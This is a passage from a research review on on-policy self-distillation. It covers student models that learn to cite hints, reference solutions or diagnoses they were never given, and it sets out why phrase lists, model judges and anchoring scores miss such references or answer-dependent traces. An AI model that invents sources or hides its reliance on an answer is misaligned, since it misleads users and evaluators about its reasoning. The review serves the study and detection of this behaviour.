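Two other training runs by Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary uses account for only a small part of the 82.7%. They added a penalty for passages of at least 32 tokens that repeated earlier parts of the rollout or matched the hidden material. With this penalty alone, the rate fell to 6.7%. The penalty would normally leave an isolated phrase like "trace the path" untouched, so the rate should have stayed high if such phrases had caused most of the matches. Excluding the same passages from the loss, without penalizing them, reduced the rate only to 73.6%. Using both measures gave 9.1%.

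Surprisingly, a penalty on long passages removed many single words. The student can't see the summary, so it is unlikely to reproduce 32 tokens of it unless many summaries share the wording. Most of the penalized text was probably stock phrasing or the student repeating itself. This would fit the average of about ten mentions per affected rollout in Tian and colleagues' runs, and it strengthens the suspicion that many citations occur in repetitive text. Neither group reports how many of the outputs with citations were loops.

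The rate also depended on the settings. With both measures in use, it was 9.1% with a minimum length of 32 tokens, 59.3% with 64, and 75.9% with 4. A stronger penalty, with the minimum still at 32, lowered the rate to 0.8%.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Student | Hidden material | Evidence of a citation | Text searched | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penaloza and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Tool calls or hints from a stronger model's attempt | Any of ten terms | Test conversations | 300 | No meaningful rise |
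| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Larger model's reasoning trace | Not specified with the curves | Not specified with the curves | 100 | Rise throughout |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B | Reasoning hint | "Hint" | Training rollouts | 275 | 57.6% and 53.2% in the last epoch |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Summary of an agent's work | "Agent", "trace" or "tool" | Responses to evaluation questions | 156 | 82.7% |

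Neither short training nor a narrow search explains why Penaloza and colleagues' student was the exception. Their run had the most steps, and their learning rate for these tasks was five times that of Tian and colleagues. They searched for ten terms, which should find more citations than searching for a single word if the terms match what the student would write, and their list included the main words from the teacher's prompts.

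Training length also doesn't explain the gap between the two highest rates. Li and colleagues' student wrote about 5,000 rollouts during training and reached 82.7%, while Tian and colleagues' students wrote 7,040 in their first epoch and were still at 1.5% or less. Both groups used the same learning rate. The looser search probably accounts for some of the difference. The loss may account for more, because Li and colleagues compared the teacher and student on the student's 100 most probable tokens at each position, not only on the token the student wrote. The teacher's prompt also repeated "agent", "trace" and "tool" several times. Of these possible causes, only the loss has been tested in a controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of it, but none scored only the token the student wrote.

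The studies also differ in who wrote the training text. Penaloza and colleagues' student learned from the teacher's text, while the students in the other three studies wrote their own. But using the teacher's text doesn't prevent a student from learning to cite material it cannot see, since Singh and colleagues' medical student model learned to do so from such text.

A more likely explanation is how π-Distill uses the teacher's text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the trace. π-Distill instead multiplies the reward's effect on each token by the student's probability for that token divided by the teacher's. If the teacher gives "hint" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.001, the factor is 1/400, so the trace barely moves the student toward the word. On average, this factor makes the reward have the same effect as if the student had written the text itself,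 so a word that doesn't help complete the task gains nothing from the reward.

In Tian and colleagues' method, the score for "hint" depends on the inverse ratio, the teacher's probability divided by the student's. With the same probabilities, that ratio is 400, so training strongly reinforces the word whenever the student writes it, whether or not the answer is right.

π-Distill has a second term that penalizes differences between teacher and student, and it too works against citations. Penaloza and colleagues noticed that "hint" was among the tokens with the largest differences. They subtract these differences from the reward for the whole conversation, so a conversation full of references to hints earns less. In the version of π-Distill that trains only the teacher, the student never trains on the text directly and changes only because it shares the teacher's weights.

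This explanation follows from the equations, but no experiment has isolated it. The tasks also differ, because a customer-service agent works from tool results and a user's replies, while the other students worked on self-contained problems. Penaloza and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with a form of on-policy self-distillation. Testing those students for the same ten terms, with no penalty for using them, would show whether the training method or the task causes the difference.

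Studies have tested the effect of the hidden material's form more directly, but each covers only part of the question. Tian and colleagues compared reasoning hints with visual cues and found that visual cues delayed citations. Penaloza and colleagues compared three kinds of material and found a rise in citations only in the teacher's own text. No study has given the same student a bare answer, a full solution and a hint in turn and counted its citations on new problems.

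### Models in public use

None of the four papers gives a rate for a deployed model. The largest student with a published rate is Li and colleagues' 9B model; they also trained a 27B student but report only its accuracy. Tian and colleagues' two students ended at similar rates despite a fourfold difference in size, but that range is too narrow to support conclusions about models many times larger.

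The rates also come from students tested during or just after self-distillation. Commercial models usually go through further training, which could remove the habit or leave it in place.

How often a model cites unseen material would depend heavily on whether the developer gave the teacher material that the student couldn't see. When developers merge several specialist models into one by on-policy distillation, as the Solar Open 2 report describes, the teachers can work from the same input as the student. In the closest of these experiments, Tian and colleagues used a larger teacher without a hint, and the word "hint" appeared in fewer than 1% of rollouts.

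## Why the usual checks miss them

A correctness filter checks only the final answer, so a trace can repeatedly cite a solution that doesn't exist and still pass. Phrase lists, model judges and anchoring scores cover the rest of the trace, but each misses something different.

### Checks on the final answer

A correctness filter can even increase the share of traces that contain citations, because a model that relies on a supplied solution gets the answer right more often and also tends to mention the solution. Nearly all phrase matches disappeared from Wu and colleagues' traces when Qwen3-8B was blocked from writing tokens it was unlikely to produce without the hint, but the share of correct traces also fell from 68.6% to 5.7%. If a developer mixed equal numbers of these restricted traces and unrestricted ones and kept only the correct traces, the unrestricted share would rise from 50% to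 92%.

Developers also can't tell from benchmark accuracy which models produce more spurious references. When Li and colleagues changed the minimum passage length in their training penalty, the share of responses with apparent citations ranged from 9.1% to 75.9%, but accuracy stayed between 56.0% and 57.0% on one test of spatial reasoning and between 46.7% and 47.0% on the other.

Some developers also search the hidden material to keep the answer out of the teacher's prompt. Wu and colleagues discarded any hint that contained the exact final answer, and had the model screen its own hints. Li and colleagues deleted lines that began with "final answer", "answer:" or "the answer". Searches like these miss an answer that the text only implies. In one of Li and colleagues' camera-movement questions, the correct option is diagonally forward and left. Their rewritten strategy for the teacher never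 names that option, but it explains how to recognize forward and leftward movement and leaves out rightward movement, so a reader could pick the correct option without looking at the photographs.

### Three phrase lists

Most published citation counts come from keyword searches. Wu and colleagues search for twelve exact phrases, Penaloza and colleagues for ten terms, and Li and colleagues for three whole words and their plurals and possessives. The lists overlap so little that they give different results for nearly every sentence in the table below. The fourth sentence comes from Singh and colleagues' medical traces, and the others are invented.

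| Sentence in a student's output | Spurious? | Wu and colleagues | Penaloza and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The reference answer is No" (no answer supplied) | Yes | Match | No match | No match |
| "The hint suggests similar triangles" (no hint supplied) | Yes | No match | Match | No match |
| "The agent's trace shows a left turn" (no trace supplied) | Yes | No match | No match | Match |
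| "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy" (no diagnosis supplied) | Yes | No match | No match | No match |
| "Using the hint in the question, let x = 3" (the question has a hint) | No | Match | Match | No match |
| "Trace the path from the door to the window" | No | No match | No match | Match |

The fourth row is the most worrying because Singh and colleagues' student model named a disease as the "ground truth" in a third of its test cases, and none of the three lists contains that phrase.

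A list can also miss citations in the experiment it was written for. The teacher's prompt in Wu and colleagues' study called its hint a "mathematical hint". If the model wrote "according to the mathematical hint", the search would miss it, because the list contains only "according to the hint". Another entry, "reference solution(s)", is probably shorthand for the singular and plural, but the published code searches for each phrase literally, so running it on the list as printed would miss every ordinary mention of a reference solution.

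Li and colleagues' search for three words would flag a harmless mention of a cleaning agent, yet it misses a student that reports a tool's results without naming the tool. In their camera example, the hidden material included a movement vector that the agent had computed by 3D reconstruction. If a student that had seen only two photographs wrote "the movement vector is (−0.38, 0.09, −0.43)", it would be presenting a measurement it didn't have, and the search would count the response as clean.

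### Model judges

A language model can detect citations by their meaning instead of by matching strings. Wu and colleagues' judge found nine citations in 588 traces in which their phrase list had found none. They scored the other methods by the list alone, so the comparison is slightly unfair to their own method, but the gap between the methods is far too large for that to matter.

Still, the figure of 0.015 per trace is a poor measure of how clean the traces are. The judge checked only "hint" and "reference", so it missed any phrase like "this doesn't match the expected answer". The nine citations could all be in one trace or in nine different ones, so the share of affected traces is between 0.2% and 1.5%. Wu and colleagues reused traces for problems with fewer than four distinct correct ones, so some of the 588 are copies, and the same citation may have been counted more than once.

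Judges are less consistent when assessing whether a trace depends on an answer it doesn't cite. Peng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to score how answer-driven 500 examples appeared. Traces written with the ordinary prompt averaged 3.56 from Claude and 4.48 from GPT-5.4. When the prompt told the writer to hide the answer, Claude's average rose to 3.59 and GPT-5.4's fell to 4.38. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so it's unclear whether the instruction helped.

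Their comparison also left out answer-blind traces, so it doesn't show what score honest reasoning would get. The judges could see the answer while scoring, and a trace that leads steadily to a known answer may look answer-driven regardless of how its writer found the answer. A judge looking for spurious references needs the student's complete input, because otherwise it can't tell an invented hint from a real one.

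### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose 10 outputs in 10,000 contain a spurious reference, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the other outputs. It will flag 8 outputs correctly and about 50 wrongly, so only 8 of the 58 flagged outputs (14%) contain a spurious reference. A developer who treated the share of outputs flagged as the rate of spurious references would report 0.58%, nearly six times the true rate of 0.1%.

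The same detector would do very well on a student that had just been through self-distillation. If half of the 10,000 outputs contained a spurious reference, as in Tian and colleagues' last epochs, the detector would flag 4,000 outputs correctly and 25 wrongly. Good results on such a student are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a model that rarely makes these references.

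If the developer knows how often the detector errs, the true rate can be recovered:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.58% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%), or about 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the developer believed that rate was 0.4%, the estimate would more than double, and if they believed it was 0.58%, the estimate would be zero. The number of false alarms would also vary by chance by about 7 from one batch of 10,000 to the next, nearly as many as the real cases caught.

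Reading the 58 flagged outputs by hand would take an afternoon and remove most of the false alarms. A model judge could do this faster, with some errors of its own. Neither would find the two real cases the detector missed, which are among the 9,942 unflagged outputs.

### What the anchoring scores miss

Peng and colleagues' three scores are meant to detect traces that depend on the answer without citing it. The simplest, lexical anchoring, measures overlap in wording:

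lexical anchoring = Σ weight(w) · min(count of w in trace, count of w in answer) / Σ weight(w) · (count of w in answer)

The sums cover the answer's content words that aren't in the question, and rarer words have higher weights. Suppose the question describes a patient with weak legs and the supplied answer is "Nemaline myopathy, confirmed by biopsy". The weights are 9 for "nemaline", 6 for "myopathy", 4 for "biopsy" and 1 for "confirmed". A trace that contains "myopathy" and "biopsy" once each scores 10/20, or 50%. A trace that contains "an inherited disease with tiny rods in the muscle fibers" scores zero, although this description points to the same diagnosis.

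Peng and colleagues built artificial traces to test how much the scores can disagree. In one, they kept the answer's punctuation, its function words and a few of its content words, and replaced everything else with placeholders. On their rescaled measure from 0 to 100, this trace's lexical score for Qwen3-8B was 6.8, lower than the 15.4 for traces written without any answer, but its trajectory score was 100. A developer who checked only the overlap in wording would have rated this disguised copy of the answer as cleaner than reasoning written without it.

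Trajectory anchoring, which compares the model's uncertainty with and without the answer, misses cases where the answer changes the model's choice but leaves it equally certain. On the derivative problem, suppose the model gives "=" a probability of 0.9 and "+" a probability of 0.1 without the answer, and adding the answer swaps them. The entropy is 0.47 bits both times, so the score is zero, even though the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 2.5 bits.

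Something similar appears in Peng and colleagues' own results. For a baseline method they label FDB, trajectory anchoring was 94% lower than with the ordinary prompt, but the KL divergence between predictions with and without the answer was only 42% lower. Five measurements per trace are probably enough for an average over thousands of traces, but a single trace's score depends on just five tokens, which will usually miss a one-sentence citation.

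### Telling the writer to hide the answer

These differences affect what a developer would conclude about the instruction to hide the answer, which slightly reduced shared wording but raised trajectory anchoring. The table shows Peng and colleagues' results on a scale where 0 is the average for answer-blind traces and 50 is the median of their four main methods. The lexical column averages the rescaled scores of individual traces, so its zero point is less exact. The first three score columns are for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

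| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Trajectory, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 49.6 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

For the 4B model, trajectory anchoring rose by about 11%. Peng and colleagues' white-bear explanation isn't the only possible one. Trajectory anchoring is a difference between two uncertainties, so it can also grow because a model without the answer has become less certain. A trace written to avoid naming its conclusion is probably vaguer, and vague text is harder to continue without the answer. The writer might then be using the answer no more than before. Reporting the two uncertainties separately would help decide between the explanations.

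The result also isn't very robust. With Qwen3-8B the rise was at most 2.4%. Peng and colleagues also measure the share of traces that score low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, which they treat as the mark of authentic reasoning. With the instruction to hide the answer, this share fell from 38.0% to 36.7% for the 4B model but rose from 37.6% to 38.9% for the 8B model.

An earlier version of their work used a different middle score, based on how unevenly uncertainty was spread along a trace. It at first seemed to show the same effect, rising from 55.9 to 57.4 under the simple instruction. The effect disappeared when they recalibrated the score against answer-blind traces, which gave 10.88 for the ordinary prompt and 10.65 for the instruction. The old score had also tracked trace length closely (rank correlation 0.72). They replaced it with trajectory anchoring, which has almost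 no relationship with length. The change was reasonable, but it means the suppression result depends on one score and mostly on one small model.

I would still take from it that a drop in shared wording is poor evidence that a trace depends less on the answer.

### When a high score means good reasoning

A good derivation makes its answer easy to predict, which is what probabilistic anchoring measures. Suppose an honest trace on the derivative problem works through 6x + 2, then 12 + 2, then 14. A model given this trace can reproduce the reference solution almost perfectly, so the trace scores 80%. Another trace contains "the answer is 14, as given" and a sentence of justification. It scores 40% because it includes the result but little of the working. The better trace therefore looks more anchored, and a blank trace would score zero, the best possible result.

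Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning should make the answer somewhat easier to predict, but argue that their low-scoring traces aren't merely empty. Students trained on those traces did better, and a judge found that 98.9% of the traces still led toward the right kind of response, compared with 99.6% under the ordinary prompt. These results support their claim about these particular traces, but don't provide a threshold above which a score is suspicious.

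The problem is worse in mathematics. Wu and colleagues compute lexical anchoring from the final answer alone, so if the answer is 14, nearly any trace that solves the problem gets the maximum overlap score. Their token restriction lowered the average from 76.46% to 41.97% over all traces, but as described earlier, the average barely changed on the problems solved both with and without the restriction. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from solving far fewer problems.

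Probabilistic anchoring has the same flaw to a lesser degree. The restriction lowered it by 6.7 percentage points across all traces, but by only 2.8 points on the problems solved both ways.

Scores also can't be compared across different kinds of task. In Peng and colleagues' chat data, answer-blind traces had an average probabilistic score of 0.26%, because such a trace rarely leads to the exact recorded response. An honest solution to a math problem would normally score far higher, so a threshold chosen on chat questions would flag many sound math solutions.

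### Tracing a sentence to its source

Provenance tracing is used to identify which model a sentence written by the trained student came from. The researcher gives the problem and the text before that sentence to three models (the teacher, the student before training, and the student after training) and records the probability each assigns to the sentence. Total probability falls as a sentence gets longer, so the comparison should use an average per token.

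The table shows how this could work after solution-seeing self-distillation. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Student before training | Teacher with the solution | Student after training | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me check that" | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | The student's existing habit |
| "+" after "6(2)" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | The teacher |
| "The reference solution says" | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.35 | The teacher |
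| "I hope it is correct", first use | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | Neither, so something else in training |

The second and third rows have the same pattern, although one is a useful correction and the other is a spurious reference. Tracing can show that a sentence probably came from the teacher, but someone still has to check whether the student's input supports it.

If the teacher is a larger model, the researcher should score each sentence a second time with the solution removed from the teacher's prompt. The teacher might still give "+" a probability of 0.9, because it can do the calculation, but it would give "the reference solution says" a much lower probability than before. That drop links the phrase to the hidden solution rather than to the teacher's general style. A frozen self-teacher doesn't need this step, because without the solution it is the same as the student before training.

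The comparison works best on the first citation in an output. One citation may make the next more probable even for the untrained student, and later citations would then look like behavior the student had before training. Few people can make this comparison for a commercial model, because it requires the original weights, the teacher and the exact training prompts, and outsiders usually have none of them.

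### A test that would support a causal claim

Tracing can show where a phrase probably came from, but only a controlled experiment can show that hidden material caused it. The experiment trains two copies of a student with the same starting weights, problems, order and settings. One copy learns from reasoning the teacher produced with hidden material in its prompt, and the other from reasoning produced without it. Because two training runs can differ by chance, the experiment needs several pairs with different random seeds.

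This comparison is simple for fine-tuning, and Lee and colleagues' paired traces already have almost the right form. In self-distillation, however, if the developer removes the solution from a frozen self-teacher's prompt, the teacher and student are the same model with the same input. Their probabilities match, so the loss is zero and the second copy learns nothing. Comparing the two copies would then mix the effect of training with the effect of the hidden material.

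One way to avoid this problem is to use a larger teacher for both copies. Tian and colleagues came close to this in their runs with a larger teacher, but the visual-cue runs also had an added module, which introduced a second difference.

Another way is to keep the solution in both self-teachers' prompts and change only its name. One prompt could call it a "reference solution" and the other a "blue notebook". If the second teacher's student then mentioned a blue notebook on problems that came without one, it almost certainly learned the phrase from that teacher. An unusual name would also nearly eliminate false alarms, making rare cases much easier to count. This test would show whether students copy the teacher's wording, but not whether they also rely on the imaginary notebook.

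Both students and the original model should then answer new problems from prompts that contain no solution, hint or passage. The researcher would shuffle the outputs and give them to reviewers who can see each prompt but don't know which model wrote the response. For each output, the reviewers would judge whether any statement cites or presupposes supplied material, and whether that material is in the prompt.

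The readers should label every output that the automatic detector flagged, along with a large random sample of the rest. Even if they find no spurious references in 500 unflagged outputs, the true rate among unflagged outputs could still be as high as about 0.6%, using the standard 95% limit of 3 divided by the sample size. In the earlier example, that would mean up to about 60 missed cases among the 9,942 unflagged outputs, compared with the 8 that the detector found.

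## Whether spurious references cause the loss of accuracy

Hidden material could cause spurious references without those references causing wrong answers. In Yang and colleagues' self-distillation run, citations rose while accuracy fell. The invented solutions may have misled the student, or the hidden material may have caused both problems separately, with the citations being easier to notice.

### Evidence that citations cost accuracy

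*DemoPSD* adopts Yang and colleagues' explanation that memorization causes the decline, not the sentences that mention a solution. A student could memorize without mentioning a solution, and vice versa. *DemoPSD* also gives a reason to expect problems even without leakage: a student that copied its teacher exactly would lose its own ability to reason.

The best evidence that spurious references themselves reduce accuracy comes from fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues' medical student model became slightly more accurate when they deleted the "ground truth" phrases from its training traces. Lee and colleagues deleted one line from each affected trace and recovered most of the lost math accuracy, but those lines stated the answer early and didn't necessarily cite anything. Nobody has done the equivalent in self-distillation, which has no finished traces to edit.

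When Li and colleagues adjusted one setting of their training penalty in self-distillation, the citation rate changed far more than accuracy did.

Accuracy can also fall when the teacher has no hidden material. In the *DOPD* experiments, Yu and colleagues saw a late decline even when only the student had the hint. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, by self-distillation. After 100 steps, all three were less accurate than the original model, including the one whose teacher saw no reference. The version whose teacher saw a full reasoning trace lost the least accuracy. Spurious references can't explain the loss in the version whose teacher saw no reference, because that teacher had nothing to cite.

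### A teacher with nothing to doubt

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the student loses the habit of expressing doubt. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" before they change their approach. A model that can see the solution has little need for these words, and a student that imitates it may stop questioning its own work.

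The first experiment measured how hidden material changes a model's writing. It gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 math problems, each of which the model solved between one eighth and one half of the time, and counted how often the model used ten hedging words, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check".

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Hedging words per response |
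|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Most of the drop in hedging comes from shorter responses, but the model also hedged less per token. It wrote about 14 hedging words per 1,000 tokens when given no help and fewer than 5 when given the full solution.

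Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model separately on 800 correct responses written without help and 800 written with the full solution in the prompt. Its AIME 2024 score went from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, but fell to 20.2% after training on those written with the solution. On MATH-500, it scored 92.2% before training, 90.9% after the unaided responses and 65.5% after those written with the solution. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, because the responses written with the solution were also about six times shorter and some may have cited the solution in the prompt.

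Two other experiments avoid the second problem because they involve no hidden solution. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper also led by Kim, describes fine-tuning two models on 800 correct traces that they had written themselves with hedging suppressed. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size because the test has only thirty questions, so the scores fell from four correct answers to two and from five to one.

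In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues penalized the ten hedging words during ordinary reinforcement learning, even in rollouts that reached the right answer. Responses became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than under self-distillation. They suggest the decline was milder because the ten words leave out many expressions of doubt. The penalty itself may also reduce accuracy, which they could measure by penalizing ten equally common words unrelated to doubt. Still, the result shows that a similar decline can occur without spurious references.

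Self-distillation from a teacher that saw the full solution lowered AIME 2024 accuracy by about 41% for the DeepSeek model, 12% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B. Responses contained an average of 21.4 expressions of uncertainty before training and 9.2 after it, as judged by GPT-5.4.

One of their examples shows such an error. The problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits, so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read downwards add up to 99. The self-distilled student correctly found that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the top row must add up to 8. It then dropped the top-row condition, counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000. An invented solution played no part in this mistake. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept rechecking its conditions and reached the correct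 answer, 45.

Less hedging doesn't always lower accuracy. On chemistry questions, self-distillation shortened responses and raised accuracy. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry set contains only six main types of question, and the test questions come from the same six. A student model trained on a type of problem can probably solve it without hedging, but overconfidence leads to mistakes on unfamiliar competition problems.

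They also asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible. This raised the number of hedging words per response from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below 182.5, and the student's accuracy still fell substantially. This result fails to rule out the hedging explanation only because the instruction restored so little hedging.

### The same teacher with and without the solution

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of whether a student model loses accuracy when its teacher sees material the student doesn't. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 37.2% on three math competitions before training. On-policy distillation from the larger Qwen3-8B raised its score to 39.2%. When the larger teacher also saw the solutions, the score fell to 35.0%. It fell to 30.8% when the teacher was a copy of the student that saw the solutions.

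The two runs with the larger teacher differed only in whether the teacher was given the solutions, so the 4.2-point difference in accuracy is hard to attribute to anything else. All five self-distilled thinking models also lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Accuracy fell less when the teacher was given only the final answer than when it was given the full solution.

Kaur and colleagues had the larger teacher score the same student text with and without the solution. In one rollout that eventually reached the correct answer, the student began a correction with "but". The teacher with the solution gave that word a log-probability 12.7 lower than the student's, which makes the word about 300,000 times less likely if these are natural logarithms. After training, the student whose teacher had solutions wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 3.79 for the student whose teacher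 had none.

This fits the hedging explanation, but the change was much smaller in the five self-distilled models. Their rate per 1,000 tokens fell by 17% for checking words, about 4% for hedging words and about 2% for backtracking words. The students expressed less doubt mainly because they wrote less. Kaur and colleagues say their measurements don't establish the cause of the lost accuracy.

They did find that the loss depends on how much the student may write. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled students matched or beat the original models, but with 32,000 tokens or more, they did as well or worse. A student that stops searching too early would produce this pattern. Invented solutions should mislead a student at any length, although at a short limit the benefit of finishing in time could hide the harm.

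### References from unrelated problems

Qwen3 models can write a long reasoning trace before answering (thinking mode) or answer more directly with thinking switched off. The accuracy losses Kaur and colleagues found came from students that wrote their training rollouts in thinking mode. When they switched thinking off for the rollouts but left it on for the tests, Qwen3-4B scored 59.0%, almost the same as its original 59.1%. With thinking on for both, its accuracy fell to 53.2%.

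This may explain why Zhao and colleagues reported gains from the same method. Kim and colleagues note that Zhao's student models wrote with thinking off, while the teacher models scored their output with thinking on. When Kim and colleagues tried this setup with Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose at first and then steadily fell. With thinking on for both student and teacher, it fell from the start.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the reference. They kept thinking off for the students in both training and testing, varied the teacher's thinking mode, and gave the teacher the correct solution, a solution to a different problem, or nothing. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B.

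| Teacher's mode | Reference in the teacher's prompt | Average after math training | Average after science training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Thinking off | Correct solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Thinking off | Another problem's solution | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking on | Correct solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking on | None | 60.3 | 60.8 |

The student model scored 8 points higher in math when its teacher was given a solution to a different problem than when the teacher was given the correct solution. The mismatched solution can't have given the teacher the answer. Shrestha and Tessier consider whether training mainly recovers reasoning that the model could already do in thinking mode. The student's predictions did shift more toward that mode than toward what the correct reference suggested, but comparison prompts built from other problems produced much the same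 pattern. Shrestha and Tessier therefore don't claim that this recovery caused the gains.

Even when the solution is unrelated, the teacher's prompt contains a reference solution that the student can't see, so the student could still learn to mention one. It would be easy to count how often each student cites a solution in its outputs. If the rates were equal, the 8 points would have to come from something else.

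These results come from one training run per condition, and they change with model size. With a thinking teacher, the correct reference improved math competition scores for the 4B student, but removing it improved all three science scores for the 1.7B student. The two teacher modes also aren't strictly comparable, because Shrestha and Tessier trained the students whose teachers had thinking off with longer rollouts and tested them with a stronger repetition penalty.

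Zhang and colleagues tested finer variations in the reference by building a set of 5,319 math problems, each with six references that ranged from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. Thinking was on for the teacher's scoring and for the tests, but off when the student wrote its training rollouts. After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with another problem's answer, 2.4 with the correct answer, 2.4 with the full trace and 3.1 with a polished solution. The gain without a reference was more than half of the largest gain.

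Unlike Shrestha and Tessier, they found that a full solution or outline from an unrelated problem did worse than the correct one, by about two points in each of two single-run comparisons. A difference between the teachers may explain this. Any worked solution might prompt a teacher with thinking off to favor more careful reasoning, while an irrelevant example would help less if the teacher already has thinking on.

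When Zhang and colleagues kept the same problems, references and tests but had the students write long training rollouts with thinking on, the gains turned into losses. This happened with all three references they tried on Qwen3-1.7B and the one they tried on SmolLM3-3B.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same reference accompanied a gain or a loss in accuracy depending on how the student wrote. This complicates Robert and Qader's view that the harm comes from the nature of the hidden information. They borrow a rule from robotics that such information is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it perceives in use, and toxic if the student must presuppose or memorize it. Kaur and colleagues' milder losses with a bare answer are roughly what the rule predicts, but the rule leaves out how the student writes because it depends only on the reference and the student's input.

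The length and mode of the rollouts can't be the whole explanation either. When the teacher and student are the same model in the same mode, their probabilities differ at the start of training only because the teacher sees a reference, so anything harmful in the first update must come from the reference. Switching off the student's thinking adds a second difference. The student can then learn from the teacher's more careful mode, and that benefit may outweigh the harm. Similarly, in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, a larger teacher helped a student that wrote with thinking on, but stopped helping when it was shown the solutions.

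I think that hidden solutions tend to hurt models that already reason at length, and that a teacher's other advantages can mask the harm. It is still unclear whether the harm comes from spurious references, lost hedging or both.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the hedging explanation by reducing or removing the loss on words such as "wait", "but" and "check". Accuracy fell by less than a point, within the margin of error. But the students' use of these words changed by about 1% or less, so the test can't show what restoring them would do. It also used the short rollouts that had produced gains. The hedging explanation is harder to reconcile with the finding that the teacher discouraged these words with both kinds of rollout, including the kind that improved the student.

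### Two weak arguments that citations are harmless

When Penaloza and colleagues penalized their teacher for citing its hidden material, its performance barely changed. This is weak evidence that the citations are harmless, because the penalty barely reduced them, and performance would likely have stayed similar even if they do harm. The citations were also accurate, since the teacher had the material, so they couldn't mislead a model the way invented citations can.

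The same experiments do show that a student can improve even while its teacher cites the hidden material more and more during training. Qwen3-8B's success rate on new customer-service tasks, without the hidden material, rose from 3.4% to 29.7%. As described earlier, that student didn't start citing the material itself.

Another argument is that the text of a trace matters less than it seems. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) fine-tuned models to answer questions using traces that broke each question into steps. Some training traces had correct steps and others incorrect ones, but the final answer was always right. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, and training on incorrect traces didn't necessarily lower accuracy.

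So a false sentence in a trace doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. But Bhambri and colleagues tested faulty steps, not citations. A citation can contain a specific answer that the model then copies, which seems to have happened with the invented diagnoses in Singh and colleagues' study.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to change one habit at a time. All of these students should start from the same thinking model and learn from the same larger teacher, with the solutions in the teacher's prompt. Another student, whose teacher isn't given the solutions, would show how much accuracy could be recovered.

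| Change to training | If citations cause the loss | If lost hedging causes it | If the rollouts' length or mode causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove citations, leave hedging low | Accuracy recovers | No recovery | No recovery |
| Restore hedging, leave citations | No recovery | Accuracy recovers | No recovery |
| Use short rollouts with thinking off, keep citations and hedging at the same rates | No recovery | No recovery | Accuracy recovers |

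If accuracy partly recovers in several rows, there is more than one cause, which seems quite likely. The condition in the last row is the hardest to set up, because changing the rollouts will normally change both habits.

Before comparing accuracy, the researcher should check that each change affected the behavior it targeted. Penaloza and colleagues' penalty barely reduced citations, and Zhang and colleagues' change to the loss barely affected hedging, so neither result shows much about whether those behaviors affect accuracy. The test set also needs to be large. With 384 problems and four attempts at each, Zhang and colleagues' comparisons had a margin of error of nearly two points, about the size of the effects in question.

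### What a reader of the trace is told

A spurious reference misinforms anyone who reads the trace, even when the answer is right. When Singh and colleagues' student model named a disease as the ground truth, the disease was usually wrong, but a reader who saw only the output could mistake it for a confirmed diagnosis on file.

Spurious references can also mislead evaluators when the answer is correct. A student model may solve a problem itself and then write that the reference solution agrees. An evaluator who reads this could reasonably suspect that the answer had leaked into the prompt and throw out a valid result. The complete prompt would show that it contained no solution, but people who see only a published trace can't check.

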